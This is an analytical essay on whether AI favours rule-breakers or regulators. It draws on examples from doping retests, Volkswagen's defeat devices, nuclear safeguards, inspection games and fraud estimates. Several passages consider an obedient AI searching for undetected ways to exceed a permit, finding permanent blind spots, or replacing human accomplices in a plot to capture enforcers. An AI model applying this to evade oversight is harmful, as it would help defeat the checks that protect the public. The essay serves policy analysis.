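# Search asymmetry between committing violations and finding them when both sides use AI

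## The argument and the terms it rests on

Search asymmetry is the difference between needing to find one item that works and needing to find all of them. Regulation seems to produce it. A company that wants to break a rule needs to find only one way to do so unnoticed, while the agency that enforces the rule appears to need to find every such way. Both sides can now hand much of the search to AI systems, and according to a common argument, equally good AI on both sides does not help the agency catch up.

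Suppose a chemical company's permit lets each of its plants release 100 kilograms of a solvent into a river per day, and treating the rest costs money. The company gives its AI system the permit, the reporting rules and the plants' operating data, and asks it for a profitable way to exceed the cap without the environmental agency noticing. The agency runs the same model with the same amount of computing power and asks it to find companies that exceed the cap. Suppose also that there are 1,000 ways to beat the cap, and the agency's system finds 990 of them and sets up a check for each. The company can still go undetected by using any of the remaining ten, provided its system can tell them from the other 990.

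Written out in steps, with "regulated actor" standing for any firm, official or other party that must follow rules which someone else enforces, the argument runs:

1. The regulated actor needs only one strategy that the regulator fails to detect.
2. The regulator must cover the whole strategy space, meaning every way in which someone could break or defeat the rule.
3. Equally capable AI improves both searches equally.
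4. So equally capable AI leaves the regulator behind.

The first two premises describe the contest before AI, and would already fit a company with a clever lawyer and an agency with a tired inspector. AI enters only at step 3, and that step is ambiguous because two sides can use the same amount of AI and benefit from it very differently. If the agency's system goes from catching 990 ways of committing a violation to catching all 1,000, it has improved by about one percent, but the company has no undetected way left.

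Step 4 is also imprecise, because "behind" may mean only that AI fails to close an existing gap, or that the gap widens as both systems improve. The conclusion that AI will weaken regulation requires the second reading, but the premises as stated support at most the first.

### Terms

Several of the words in these steps sound interchangeable and are not. The examples below all come from the solvent permit.

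| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Conduct that breaks a rule as a court or agency would apply it | A plant releases 140 kilograms in a day and reports 95. |
| Loophole | A way to defeat a rule's purpose while arguably keeping to its wording | The company splits one plant into two on paper, and each half releases 90 kilograms. |
| Strategy space | All the ways in which someone could break or defeat the rule, used or not | False reports, divided plants and every other route past the cap, including routes that nobody has thought of yet. |
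| Actual conduct | The acts that a regulated actor has in fact carried out, which leave records and effects | Last month's solvent purchases, pump logs and discharges. |
| Detection | Bringing a particular act or scheme to the regulator's attention | The agency's system flags a plant that buys far more solvent than its products and reported waste account for. |
| Recognition | Judging correctly that an act already under examination is a violation | An inspector with the company's papers in front of her concludes that the two half-plants are one plant under the permit. |
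| Offense-defense balance | How effective investment in attack is relative to investment in defence, for a given kind of contest | If the agency must spend three dollars to cancel out each dollar that the company spends on hiding releases, the balance favours the company. |

Whether an arrangement is a violation or a loophole depends on the people who apply the rule. If a court decides that the two half-plants count as one plant, the arrangement that the company's lawyers called a loophole was a violation all along. Nobody can be sure which it is until the court decides, but it belongs to the strategy space either way.

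An official can also detect an arrangement without recognizing it as a violation. She might read the papers for the divided plant on the day the company files them and approve the arrangement by mistake. A better search would not prevent this mistake, because she already has the papers.

The strategy space is a set of possibilities, most of which nobody will ever use. Actual conduct is what one company did, and it can leave traces even when the company used a method the agency had never considered, since the extra solvent is in the river whatever the method. Premise 2 concerns only the strategy space and doesn't establish that an agency has to search that space at all.

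The term "offense-defense balance" comes from the study of war, where it first described how easily one state could capture another's territory. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) use it more widely. They write the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. One way to measure the balance is to pick a level of success and divide D by the smallest A that achieves it. If the defender has invested $1 million and the attacker needs $3 million to reach that level, the measure is one third. A higher number means an easier attack. The other way is to fix the ratio between the two investments and measure the attacker's expected success.

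When both sides have equal AI, that ratio is one, so the quantity of interest is F(D, D), which may not stay constant as D grows. In the two cases that Garfinkel and Dafoe model, ground invasions and the search for unknown software flaws, equal growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

They also define any such balance relative to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. The five frameworks in Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* range in scope from a specific system facing a threat to every attacker and defender in cyberspace. Claims about regulation should be equally specific. The solvent example sets one company against one agency. An agency might win most such contests, but the river could still be polluted because it failed to catch a few companies out of hundreds.

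### Where "one against all" comes from

On 12 October 1984 the Provisional IRA, a paramilitary group that fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, bombed the Brighton hotel where Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was staying with much of her cabinet for their party's conference. The bomb killed five people, but Thatcher survived. The group's statement that day included a line that people still repeat, "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always". McIntyre (2024), in *The Iron Lady and the IRA*, takes this wording from a 2001 book by Peter Taylor, and Mac Donncha (2009) gives the same words in *Remembering the Past*, an article for a republican newspaper. Other printings differ by a word or so.

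The police account of what went wrong fits premise 2 closely. *IRA bomb kills 3 at Brighton* (Riddell, Brown and Wood, 1984) reports that the chief constable of Sussex, Roger Birch, conceded that the bombers had found a gap in his precautions. His force had planned mainly for a lobby by striking miners. He also thought total security at conference hotels was impossible in a democratic society. *Thatcher, IRA Trade Barbs as Tories Meet in Brighton* (Los Angeles Times) reports that more than 1,500 police officers were on duty when the Conservatives returned to the town four years later, and that the IRA said it was delighted at the expense.

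The IRA's line is about repetition. An attacker with a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. The Irish Times' *Heavily infiltrated ‘Real IRA’ needs to ‘get lucky’ only once* applies the same reasoning to a later group, which seemed intent on attacking until one attack succeeded. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that a failed attempt does the attacker no harm. But after Brighton, police caught Patrick Magee, who had planted the bomb, without having to anticipate every way of bombing a hotel. They matched him to a partial palm print on a hotel registration card and arrested him the following June.

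Computer security took up a different version, in which the defender has to guard many doors at once and the attacker picks whichever one is open. This is usually called the "defender's dilemma". Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015) took the phrase as the title of their study for the research organisation RAND, *The Defender's Dilemma*, but they did not coin it. In a 2009 post on the TaoSecurity blog, *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, the writer assumed that everyone already knew the phrase, which meant that an intruder has to exploit only one victim to compromise a whole enterprise.

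Libicki and colleagues make a more guarded claim than the slogan. They write that defenders rarely leave known holes open for long, so a hacker's success often depends on finding a hole that is unknown or at least unwatched. Libicki and colleagues also interviewed 18 security chiefs, and they warn that the sample was too small and informal to support statistics, but most of the chiefs thought that attackers had the upper hand and would keep it. The researchers expect that defenders would eventually come out ahead if networks and software stopped changing, but the industry keeps building new things that have new holes. A regulator has a similar problem whenever the business it oversees changes faster than its rules do.

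They also argue that an organisation should aim to minimise the sum of its security spending and its losses from attacks, rather than to achieve perfect coverage. A system that is hard enough to crack may stop being worth a hacker's effort. Security has to be close to impenetrable only against an opponent, such as a state intelligence service, that is determined to get into that particular system. Premise 2, taken at full strength, describes this last case. Most companies deciding whether to cheat on a permit look more like the hacker who can go elsewhere or decide that the job is not worth doing.

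Some security writers reject the defender's dilemma, commonly stated as the idea that defenders must be right all the time and the attacker just once. *Defender's Advantage* calls it both demoralizing and incorrect. The TaoSecurity post sets beside it an "intruder's dilemma", in which the defender has to detect only one indicator of the intruder's presence to start responding. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* restates the defender's dilemma for AI and keeps the asymmetry, with an attacker who needs one working path and a defender who must block every path to every objective. It expects that the balance favours attackers today but may favour defenders over time, as they use AI to reduce the number of flaws.

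### An obedient system and its owner

Much work on AI safety aims at systems that reliably do what their owners want. If this work succeeds completely, the chemical company will have a system that looks for a way past the solvent cap at the company's request and reports its findings only to the company. The system's obedience would serve the company without protecting the people who live downstream.

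A company that breaks rules without AI needs people to help it. An engineer has to alter the log, or a lawyer has to draft the misleading papers, and either can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. If an obedient AI system takes over the search for ways to break the rules, and perhaps some of the work of breaking them, fewer people get the chance to object. The check on the company's owner then has to come from outside, from agencies, courts and anyone else who can see what the company does.

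A developer could train its systems to refuse such requests. That would help, but an honest compliance department would also ask for a list of every way a plant might breach its permit, and the same list could be used to prevent violations or commit them. A system that refuses its owner is also no longer perfectly obedient, and someone other than the owner has to insist on the refusal and check that it works. So outside institutions still have to do some of the searching, and the quality of their search matters more as the systems they face get better at following orders.

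### What "equal AI" holds fixed

Equal AI means that the company and the agency have the same models and the same computing power. Many real agencies will have less of both, but the argument assumes equality to rule out funding as the explanation for a loss. A poorly funded agency could lose to a rich company because it lacks money, and a legislature could respond with a bigger budget. But if an agency with equal AI still loses, the cause must be the structure of the contest, and matching the company's spending will not fix it.

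Libicki and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders in computer security often use the same tools. They give the example of Metasploit, a program for testing whether known break-in methods work on a system.

The assumption applies to one pair at a time. An agency that watches a thousand companies with only as much computing power as one of them is short of resources, however the search is structured.

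Giving both sides the same software does not remove their differences in information and legal power, which are part of the structure under examination. The company knows what its plants did last night, while the agency knows what the company reported and whatever it can measure in the river. The agency can also demand documents and impose fines, which the company cannot do.

Can an actor get what it wants from a single undetected violation, and must a regulator search every possible violation to stop it? Who gains as both sides search harder, in theory and in the record of software security? How much does the answer change when closing one loophole opens another, or when an agency examines a violation and fails to recognise it? If the regulator comes out behind, can lawmakers write rules that make the actor do more of the searching?

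## Whether one undetected violation is enough

Premise 1, that the regulated actor needs only one strategy the regulator fails to detect, conflates two tasks. The company has to find a way past the solvent cap and then use it without the agency noticing. An AI system can do the first task on the company's own computers, where the agency sees nothing. The second takes place at the plant, in the accounts and in the river, and lasts as long as the company wants to keep saving money.

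How long a violator must go undetected depends on what each violation is worth. Suppose treating the solvent costs $50 a kilogram and one plant releases 40 kilograms a day above its cap. The plant saves $2,000 a day, or $60,000 in a thirty-day month, which would hardly justify risking the permit. To save $3.6 million, the company has to hide the excess releases for sixty months in a row.

### The arithmetic of repetition

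Let p be the chance that the agency detects the scheme in any one month. If detection is independent from month to month, the company's chance of going undetected for T months is (1 − p)^T.

| Monthly chance of detection | Undetected after 12 months | After 20 months | After 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 82% | 55% |
| 5% | 54% | 36% | 5% |
| 10% | 28% | 12% | 0.2% |

This reverses the IRA's arithmetic, because here the agency has to be lucky only once. With a 5 percent chance of detection each month, it has a 64 percent chance of at least one detection in twenty months.

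At 5 percent a month, a plant that plans to cheat for five years will on average collect about nineteen months of savings, or $1.1 million, before the agency catches it or the five years end. Whether that makes cheating unprofitable on average depends on the size of the fine. For a 90 percent chance of lasting all sixty months, the company's AI has to find a method with p below 0.18 percent, or about one in 570, which is a much stricter requirement than usually getting past the agency.

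The exponent in the formula counts opportunities for detection, and these increase with the number of plants and steps as well as months. If the company uses its method at ten plants for six months, it has the same 5 percent chance of escaping detection as it would at one plant over sixty months. Each step in a scheme also adds an opportunity for detection. Suppose that the excess releases require the company each month to hide some purchases, alter a log, file a false report and rely on an employee's silence, and that each of these carries a 2 percent risk of exposing the scheme. The company's chance of getting through one month undetected is 0.98^4, or 92 percent. Over a year, which involves 48 such steps, the chance falls to 38 percent.

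Nobody can observe p directly, because nobody can count the violations that regulators miss. Drug testing in sport gives a rough idea, since researchers have separately estimated how many athletes dope. *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* (Westmattelmann, Sprenger and colleagues, 2025) reports that 0.7 to 1.2 percent of tests come back positive, while most estimates put the share of athletes who dope between 5 and 18 percent. If testers picked athletes at random and every positive were genuine, one test would catch between 4 percent (0.7 divided by 18) and 24 percent (1.2 divided by 5) of the dopers who took it. A doper who took ten such tests would have about a two-thirds chance of passing them all at the low figure and a 6 percent chance at the high one. Real testers concentrate on athletes they suspect, so the chance of catching an average doper is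 probably lower than these estimates.

The formula also assumes that the chance of detection in each month is independent of the others, and that assumption can fail in the company's favour. If the agency's AI runs the same check on the same kind of report every month and misses the scheme in January, it will probably miss it in February for the same reason. Suppose that half of the available methods carry a 10 percent monthly risk of detection and the other half carry none. A company that picks at random still faces an average risk of 5 percent in the first month. But its chance of going undetected for sixty months is 50 percent instead of 5 percent, because half the time it has chosen a method that the agency will never detect. If the company's AI can tell which methods carry no risk, the company can avoid detection indefinitely, and premise 1 holds.

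So the premise depends on whether permanent blind spots exist and whether the company can identify them. An agency can make both less likely by varying its checks. The International Olympic Committee (2017) does this with drug tests. It keeps its exact testing plan secret because the plan would help cheats, and it argues that unpredictable testing deters doping better than predictable testing.

### The intruder's dilemma

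The company's need to stay hidden is what Richard Bejtlich calls the "intruder's dilemma" in the TaoSecurity post. He thinks the dilemma applies even on a single computer, because an intruder there leaves many kinds of signs, and the chance of discovery rises as the intruder spreads to other machines.

He adds the condition that the defender must be able to see the signs. A security team often can't arrange that, because other departments own the machines. An environmental agency has the same trouble if the law doesn't let it meter the outflow pipe. If no trace of the company's conduct ever reaches anyone outside, p is zero, and the company's chance of escaping stays at 100 percent however long the violations continue.

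The Cloud Security Alliance, in the paper that restated the defender's dilemma for AI, describes the contest from the attacker's side as an "OR-of-ANDs". An attacker can take any of many paths to a target (the OR), but must get past every layer of defence on that path (the AND). If each of three layers lets an attacker through one time in ten, a path works one time in a thousand. With a hundred such paths, the chance that at least one works is about 9.5 percent. The alliance chose these numbers as an illustration and did not measure them.

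In that calculation, the attacker can try all hundred paths without any risk of being caught. Suppose instead that each failed attempt carries a 5 percent risk that the defender catches the attacker and ends the campaign. The chance of success then falls from 9.5 percent to about 2 percent, because the defender usually catches the attacker long before the hundredth path.

The "any path" description fits best when an attacker loses nothing by failing and needs only one success to reach his goal. A thief who copies a customer database has what he wanted, and catching him later doesn't make the data secret again. Bejtlich's description fits when the intruder has to stay inside the system to profit.

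The solvent company is in both positions, one after the other. It first chooses its method in private, where its AI can reject a hundred bad ideas without risk. It doesn't need to try the methods if it can compare them on paper. In one of the alliance's examples, an attacker can reach the same data by a route that works once in a billion attempts or by one that works about once in 2,200, and takes the second. A better AI improves this kind of choice, so the company starts with a lower p. But once the plant is releasing solvent, every step has to work every month, and the company becomes the side that must avoid every mistake.

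### Evidence that outlasts the violation

The company can still be caught after the violation ends, because an agency can re-examine archived reports, invoices and physical samples with tools that did not exist when they were archived. The Olympics are a well-documented example, as the IOC has stored athletes' samples for retesting since the Athens Games of 2004.

The IOC's laboratories carried out 4,800 tests during the 2008 Beijing Games, and the IOC's *Anti-doping rule violations during or after the Games* (2020) lists seven violations found at the time. The IOC later retested 1,053 of the stored samples with better methods and found 65 more violations. The 2012 London Games followed the same pattern, and the IOC withdrew 31 London medals. *Re-Analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) gives the final count. It was published by the International Testing Agency, an independent body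 that took over the retesting programme in 2018.

| Games | Violations found during the Games | Samples tested again later | Violations found in the later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2008 | 7 | 1,053 | 65 |
| London 2012 | 9 | 2,727 | 73 |

At both Games, about nine in ten of the violations in these counts were found only by re-testing. The IOC and the ITA chose which samples to re-test by risk, based on sport, country and intelligence, so the results don't show how many athletes doped overall. They do show that a negative test at the time was weak evidence that an athlete hadn't doped.

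Most of the London cases came from a new test for long-term metabolites, breakdown products of steroids that stay in the body longer than the substances laboratories had looked for before. *Doping practices in international weightlifting* describes how athletes had stopped taking steroids before the 2008 and 2012 Games so that the traces would clear in time. This worked against the tests used then. The new methods later doubled the period over which laboratories could detect some steroids, and re-testing exposed 61 weightlifters, 34 of them medallists. These athletes had satisfied premise 1 by finding a strategy that the regulator failed to detect, but it stopped working years later, when they could no longer change the samples they had given.

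The assumption of equal AI compares the two sides at one date, but an agency can search the same records again with better AI. A company that falsifies its pump logs in 2026 has to evade both the AI the agency uses that year and the AI it runs on those logs in 2031. The company can change its future conduct in response to a better detector, but not what it has already done. The faster AI improves, the harder it is for the company's system to predict what a later one will be able to infer from old records.

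Results from the 2016 Rio Games suggest that the gain from re-testing depends on how much the tools have improved in between. The Rio laboratory already had the steroid test that produced most of the London cases (ITA, 2023). Re-testing had produced ten adverse findings when the ITA (2026) announced in January that the Rio programme was nearly complete, and an ITA (2026) notice in March added another, compared with 73 from London. The better initial test is one explanation, though fewer athletes may also have doped after the Beijing and London results came out.

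Stored evidence adds draws to the formula because the agency can keep searching after the violation ends. Suppose a company cheats for twelve months at a 5 percent monthly risk of detection and then stops. If the agency searches the company's old records once a year for the next eight years, with a 5 percent chance of success each time, the company faces twenty draws instead of twelve. Its chance of escaping detection falls from 54 percent to 36 percent.

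### What cuts later detection short

Every archive search has a deadline, which was eight years for the Beijing and London samples and is ten years for samples from 2015 onwards. In the Rio programme, cases ran up to the limit. The ITA reports that on 18 September 2026 the sports arbitration court disqualified a Belarusian wrestler, who had finished fifteenth, over a sample from 12 August 2016.

The evidence may also be lost after the deadline. Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine* quotes the rule for Beijing, under which the laboratory could keep the samples after eight years only if all means of identifying the athletes were destroyed. The IOC had re-tested 1,053 of about 4,800 samples, so future methods can't identify violators from the more than 3,700 others.

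Searching can also use up evidence. Each athlete gave a limited amount of urine, so the IOC prefers to wait for new tests, in some cases until close to the eight-year mark. An agency can search a copy of a digital record as often as it likes, but a company holds many of its own records and can delete them once the law allows.

Someone also has to do the searching. The IOC re-tested only 110 of nearly 3,700 samples from Athens, according to DW's *Retests yes, but not really*, although the World Anti-Doping Agency had advised it to re-test three times as many. Five athletes still tested positive. Cheap AI might help most in cases like this, where the search was limited by effort rather than evidence.

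Late detection is also a weaker threat than early detection. Westmattelmann and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 146 elite athletes, who considered re-testing only moderately effective. *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime* reports that athletes consider late detection half as strong a deterrent as being caught soon after the sample is taken. In a simulation by Westmattelmann and colleagues of athletes deciding whether to dope, storing more samples for longer reduced doping, with diminishing returns at higher levels. The result depends on assumed detection rates (20 percent for an ordinary test, rising for stored samples as methods improve), so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

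### The single irreversible act

The objections to premise 1 so far all depend on time passing, either because the violator must repeat the violation or because the regulator can come back to it. Some violations don't need to be repeated, and the regulator can't come back to them.

Suppose a group of officials plans to take control of the body that would otherwise prosecute them. If they succeed, they will choose its staff and decide which cases it brings. With a 5 percent chance of detection before they finish, they have a 95 percent chance of getting away with it, and those odds don't fall over time because they only need to succeed once. The evidence afterwards may be plentiful and even public, but nobody with the power to punish them will use it. Storing records for ten years doesn't help, because the people who would search them now answer to the officials.

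Premise 1 holds here in full because the gain includes escape from punishment. An act can be irreversible without providing that escape. AP's *Medalist among 7 athletes caught doping in fresh tests from 2016 Rio* (2026) reports that one of the positive samples belonged to a sprinter who reached the 200 metres final in Rio. Ella Nelson of Australia was the fastest runner who failed to qualify, in the only Olympic event of her career. No ruling can give Nelson that final. But the sprinter still faces disqualification ten years later, because doping in 2016 gave her no power over the people who run the tests.

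Most breaches of ordinary regulation are even further from the hard case. A polluter must keep polluting to keep saving, and a business that hides part of its income usually has to hide it again every year. But an owner who sells a company and conceals the profit may need only one false tax return, although the tax authority can reopen that return until the limitation period ends. A firm that pays out its profits and dissolves before the agency catches it comes closer to the hard case, because there is nobody left to fine.

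An enforcer has to stop a seizure of power before it happens, while the intruder's dilemma still applies. The officials planning it have to recruit people, move money and exchange messages, and any of these steps can expose them. If the plan has twenty such steps, each with an independent 5 percent risk of detection, they have a 36 percent chance of reaching the final act undetected, the same as the company that pollutes for twenty months.

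If an obedient AI system does work that would otherwise need human accomplices and reduces the exposed steps from twenty to five, the officials' chance of going undetected rises to 77 percent. To bring it back down to 36 percent, the enforcer's AI would have to detect each remaining step with a probability of almost 19 percent instead of 5. Having the same AI as the officials doesn't guarantee that, because even a better detector can't detect a conversation that no longer takes place.

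The people who design institutions can add steps back. If three separate bodies can each punish the officials, the officials have to take over all three to escape punishment. If they have an even chance of taking over each one, they succeed one time in eight. This works only if the takeovers are independent. If the same office appoints the heads of all three bodies, the officials need to take over only that office.

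## Whether a regulator must search every possible violation

The excess solvent goes into the river whichever method the company uses to hide it, so an agency with a meter at the outflow pipe would detect it without knowing the method. Under Premise 2, the regulator must search every possible strategy, which is unnecessary in this case.

A regulator that meters plants has to check only what they did, which is a much smaller set than all the ways they could break the rule. A company with ten plants has 3,650 plant-days in a year, and on each one the plant either exceeded its cap or didn't. A better AI can give the company new ways to break the rule every week, but the number of plant-days to check stays the same.

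### Checking a sample

The agency doesn't have to check all of the conduct either. Suppose a company makes 10,000 transactions in a year, and 100 of them (1 percent) are violations. The agency picks transactions at random, and we assume for now that it recognises every violation it examines. Each check has a 99 percent chance of picking a lawful transaction, so the chance that 300 checks find no violations is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Checking 3 percent of the transactions therefore gives the agency about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation.

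| Violations among 10,000 transactions | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 300 |
| 10 | about 2,600 |
| 2 | about 7,800 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

The number of random checks a regulator needs depends mainly on the violation's footprint, the share of an actor's conduct it must occupy to be profitable, and hardly at all on the company's size. If 1 percent of ten million transactions are violations, 300 random checks will find at least one 95 percent of the time. A company that inflates its sales all year has a large footprint, so a small sample will probably catch it. If a company needs only one bad transaction, the agency would have to check nearly everything to be confident of finding it.

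A violator can try to make a violation harder to find by concentrating it in fewer days. The solvent company saved $3.6 million over five years by releasing 40 kilograms too much every day, so one unannounced measurement on any day would have exposed it. It could have saved the same amount by releasing 1,000 kilograms too much on 72 of those 1,800 days. The agency would then have needed about fifteen unannounced measurements a year for a 95 percent chance of measuring on one of the 72 days. But the plant would have released eleven times its cap on each of those days, and someone downstream would have been much more likely to notice.

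The money in accounting fraud is also concentrated. *Fraud Power Laws* reports that the largest 20 percent of detected misstatements that inflated income account for 92 percent of the total misstated amount. An auditor can find much of the misstated money with few checks by sampling entries in proportion to their dollar value, so that a $10 million entry is a thousand times as likely to be checked as a $10,000 one. Undetected misstatements may follow a different pattern.

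Some inspectors already sample this way. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) describes an international standard for inspecting shipments for pests, in which the sample size depends on the level of infestation inspectors want to detect and how confident they want to be of detecting it. The standard also includes the "efficacy of detection", because an inspector can look at an infested plant and miss the pest. If inspectors notice only half of the violations they examine, they need 600 checks instead of the 300 in the example.

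AI makes the most difference to the last row of the table. An agency that pays people to examine transactions may be unable to afford 9,500 checks, but a system that reads digital records for a few cents each can check all 10,000. People still have to sort the results, because with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the system would flag about 100 innocent transactions along with the one violation.

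Sampling also works only if the company can't tell which items the agency will check, or can't change them in time. Car emissions regulators lost this advantage.

### Volkswagen

Before regulators allow a car model on sale, a laboratory runs it on rollers through a fixed speed profile and measures the exhaust. The profile is public so that independent parties can repeat the test. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, describes how Volkswagen's diesel cars compared the time since the engine started and the distance travelled with the known profiles. When the drive didn't match a test, the engine software disabled some emission controls, and some cars released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory test had almost no chance of finding this because the cars complied during the test.

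Road tests revealed the excess emissions before anyone outside the industry knew what caused them. Researchers at West Virginia University drove two Volkswagen diesels fitted with portable instruments, and in May 2014 they published results showing emissions far above the legal limit. California's air regulator began to investigate. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. According to the notice, Volkswagen admitted to the software only when the regulators would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

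Volkswagen's software had meanwhile become better at recognising the laboratory test. Firmware from December 2014 also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which a driver has no reason to turn when the car is on rollers. This did not hide the cars' emissions on the road.

Once researchers knew the mechanism, they could search for it quickly. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searches engine firmware for code that compares the current drive with a test profile. They analysed 926 firmware images and identified 406 potential defeat devices, the legal term for equipment that weakens emission controls in normal driving. In 333 of the 406, at least one of the profiles was active. The program averaged less than two minutes per image, at least a hundred times faster than a test on rollers.

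But the program looks only for Volkswagen's kind of device. Contag and colleagues found a different kind in the Fiat 500X by studying its firmware and documentation. A timer changed the rules for cleaning the car's catalyst about 27 minutes after the engine started, roughly the length of a standard test. European authorities were already investigating Fiat Chrysler because road tests had shown higher emissions than laboratory tests had. So road tests showed signs of both methods, including the one the program was not designed to find.

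The alarm came only after Volkswagen had used the device in a dozen models over at least six years. Excess emissions on the road also don't prove cheating, since hills and cold weather raise emissions too. The code was better evidence of intent, because a manufacturer has little innocent reason to make an engine check whether it is following an official test. Kirill Levchenko, a co-author of the research, said in UC San Diego's news release that testing on rollers "is just not enough anymore".

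### Nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors set explicit detection targets. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert material from civil nuclear programmes into weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. A state that wants a bomb can't manage with much less than that, however clever its plan.

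Suppose a store holds 400 containers with one kilogram of plutonium each, and the state empties eight of them. Inspectors who check 11 containers at random have a 20 percent chance of finding at least one of the eight. With 33 containers the chance is 50 percent, and with 100 it is 90 percent. The agency conventionally treats these three probabilities as low, medium and high. The glossary's example is a check on fresh fuel with a 50 percent chance of detecting gross defects, which are items missing most or all of their material. Inspectors want a high probability before spent fuel goes into storage casks, because they can't easily check it again afterwards.

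These are planning targets, and actual inspections may do better or worse because of instrument errors. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* uses typical inspection data to estimate how likely inspectors are to detect diversions of up to two significant quantities.

A state could also take the plutonium a little at a time, but the same total would still be missing from the site. Inspectors compare the site's accounts with the material there over each accounting period, so they don't need to know how the plutonium left.

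A secret facility has no declared accounts to compare, so here the IAEA does search strategies. It works out the plausible sequences of steps a state could take to acquire a significant quantity. In one of the glossary's examples, the state diverts declared spent fuel, reprocesses it without telling the agency, and turns the plutonium into metal at a secret site. This task is much smaller than the one in premise 2, because the agency considers only technically plausible paths, and many of these share a step that inspectors can watch.

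### How much detection deters

A nuclear inspector can stop violations by detecting them or by making them too risky to attempt. A 50 percent chance of detection can therefore be enough, though it would be low if the inspector had to detect every violation to stop it.

The economics of this goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. Suppose a violator keeps a gain g if undetected, and otherwise loses the gain and pays a fine F. If the chance of detection is p, the violation is worth (1 − p)g − pF on average, which is zero or less when p is at least g/(g + F).

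| Fine | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 9 times the gain | 10% |
| 4 times the gain | 20% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% |
| A quarter of the gain | 80% |

If the law caps the fine at $1 million, a company that stands to gain $100,000 will comply when its chance of detection is above about 9 percent. For a gain of $3.6 million the threshold is 78 percent, and for $100 million it is 99 percent. At 99 percent the regulator does have to detect almost every violation, as premise 2 claims, but the reason is that the fine is small relative to the gain. The same happens without a cap if the gain is enormous. Officials who expect to take control of a government, for example, may not be deterred by any punishment a court could impose.

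The condition also applies only if a detected violator gives up the gain. If the company keeps the gain and pays only the fine, the required chance of detection rises to g/F. A fine equal to the gain then deters only if detection is certain, and a smaller fine never deters.

Real companies don't know p exactly, and they don't all treat risk alike. A cautious company may comply even when the formula implies that cheating is profitable, while a company close to bankruptcy may cheat even when the formula implies that it isn't, because it couldn't pay the fine.

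### The inspection game

The deterrence condition holds p fixed, but an agency chooses how often to inspect, and it may inspect less when companies comply. Economists call this interaction an inspection game.

Suppose an inspection costs the agency $500 and prevents $10,000 of damage if the plant is in violation. Inspecting is worthwhile only if at least 5 percent of plants are cheating. If every plant complies, the agency stops inspecting, and plants start to cheat. If every plant cheats, the agency inspects them all, and cheating becomes unprofitable. In equilibrium, 5 percent of plants cheat and the agency inspects at the rate g/(g + F), where g is a plant's gain from undetected cheating and F is its loss if caught. At that rate, a plant is indifferent between cheating and complying.

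A higher fine then reduces inspections without reducing cheating. If the legislature raises the fine from four times the gain to nine times, the agency needs to inspect only 10 percent of plants instead of 20. The agency saves money, but 5 percent of plants still cheat. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, derive this result for agencies that ignore past data and for agencies that inspect only when the immediate benefit justifies the cost. An agency that could commit to inspecting slightly more often than the threshold would deter all cheating. A law that requires a fixed number of random inspections is one way to make that commitment.

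Better prediction doesn't automatically help. In the model, the risk of violations rises and falls over time, and the agency learns about it only by inspecting. An agency that inspects only where its data predict violations stops learning about places that look safe. Over the long run, it does no better than an agency that ignores its data. An agency does better if it also inspects some places that look safe. Companies then face more inspections than the inspections' immediate benefit would justify, and fewer companies cheat.

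Che and colleagues also mention a more encouraging case, New York City's search for illegally divided dwellings, which are a fire hazard. Inspectors used to follow up the complaints that sounded most serious, and only 13 percent of those visits found conditions bad enough for an order to vacate. After the city began to predict violations from its combined records, the share rose above 70 percent. A high hit rate doesn't show how many dangerous buildings the inspectors never visited. But in the model, predictions do help an agency that also learns of violations without inspecting, as New York did through complaints.

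The result most relevant to equal AI is that the benefit of extra inspections disappears if companies can see the same detection history as the agency. They can then work out how closely it is watching at any moment and adjust how often they cheat. An agency can therefore share its choice of AI model with a company more safely than its inspection data. It also has to stop the company's AI from inferring its targets from the pattern of past visits. Choosing some targets at random makes them harder to infer.

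### How much corporate fraud comes to light

The inspection game does not show how high p is in practice. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated p for large American companies using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen audited about one-fifth of large listed companies in 2001, including the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal broke that autumn. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) had reason to look at them closely.

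The economists counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001, when nobody could have anticipated this scrutiny. They assumed that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and that the scrutiny exposed all of the clients' fraud. Under those assumptions, the normal chance of detection is the rate of exposed fraud among other companies divided by the rate among Andersen's clients. If fraud was exposed at 3 percent of Andersen's clients and 1 percent of other companies, that chance would be one in three.

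Their best estimate is 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 to 45 percent. It varies with the measure of fraud, from 29 percent for securities fraud that auditors exposed to 52 percent for cases in which the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US securities regulator, took enforcement action. An earlier version, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), gave an estimate of one quarter.

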